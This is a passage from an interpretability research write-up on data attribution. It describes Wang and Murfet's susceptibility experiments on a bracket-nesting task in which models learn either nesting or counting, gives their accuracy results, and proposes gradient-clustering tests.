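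This is causal evidence that these tokens help build the circuit. But the tokens mostly come from repeated sequences, which are what the circuit copies, so a simple rule that finds repeated sequences might have worked as well. A similar test of a gradient cluster should therefore include a group chosen by such a rule.

Their other experiment had two known mechanisms. Models learned to judge whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested, but the training data left out every sequence that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets of each type. Testing the model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts would accept them.

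Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find sequences that should make one of the two solutions more complex, meaning that its weights have less room to vary. In theory, training should then be less likely to reach that solution. They generated more sequences of each kind and trained 100 models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
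| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

All 100 models learned to count when trained on more "almost nested" sequences. The "almost equal" sequences moved models towards nesting. They were supposed to do this by making the counting solution more complex, but they made both solutions simpler, especially nesting. The method found useful data in both cases but predicted the mechanism correctly in only one.

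The bracket task would also be a good test for gradient clustering, because the two kinds of model use different rules but give the same answers to all the original training examples. Researchers could cluster the gradients of the same sequences in several models of each kind. Clusters that are similar across all the models reflect the sequences themselves, while clusters that are similar only among models that use the same rule reflect the mechanism.
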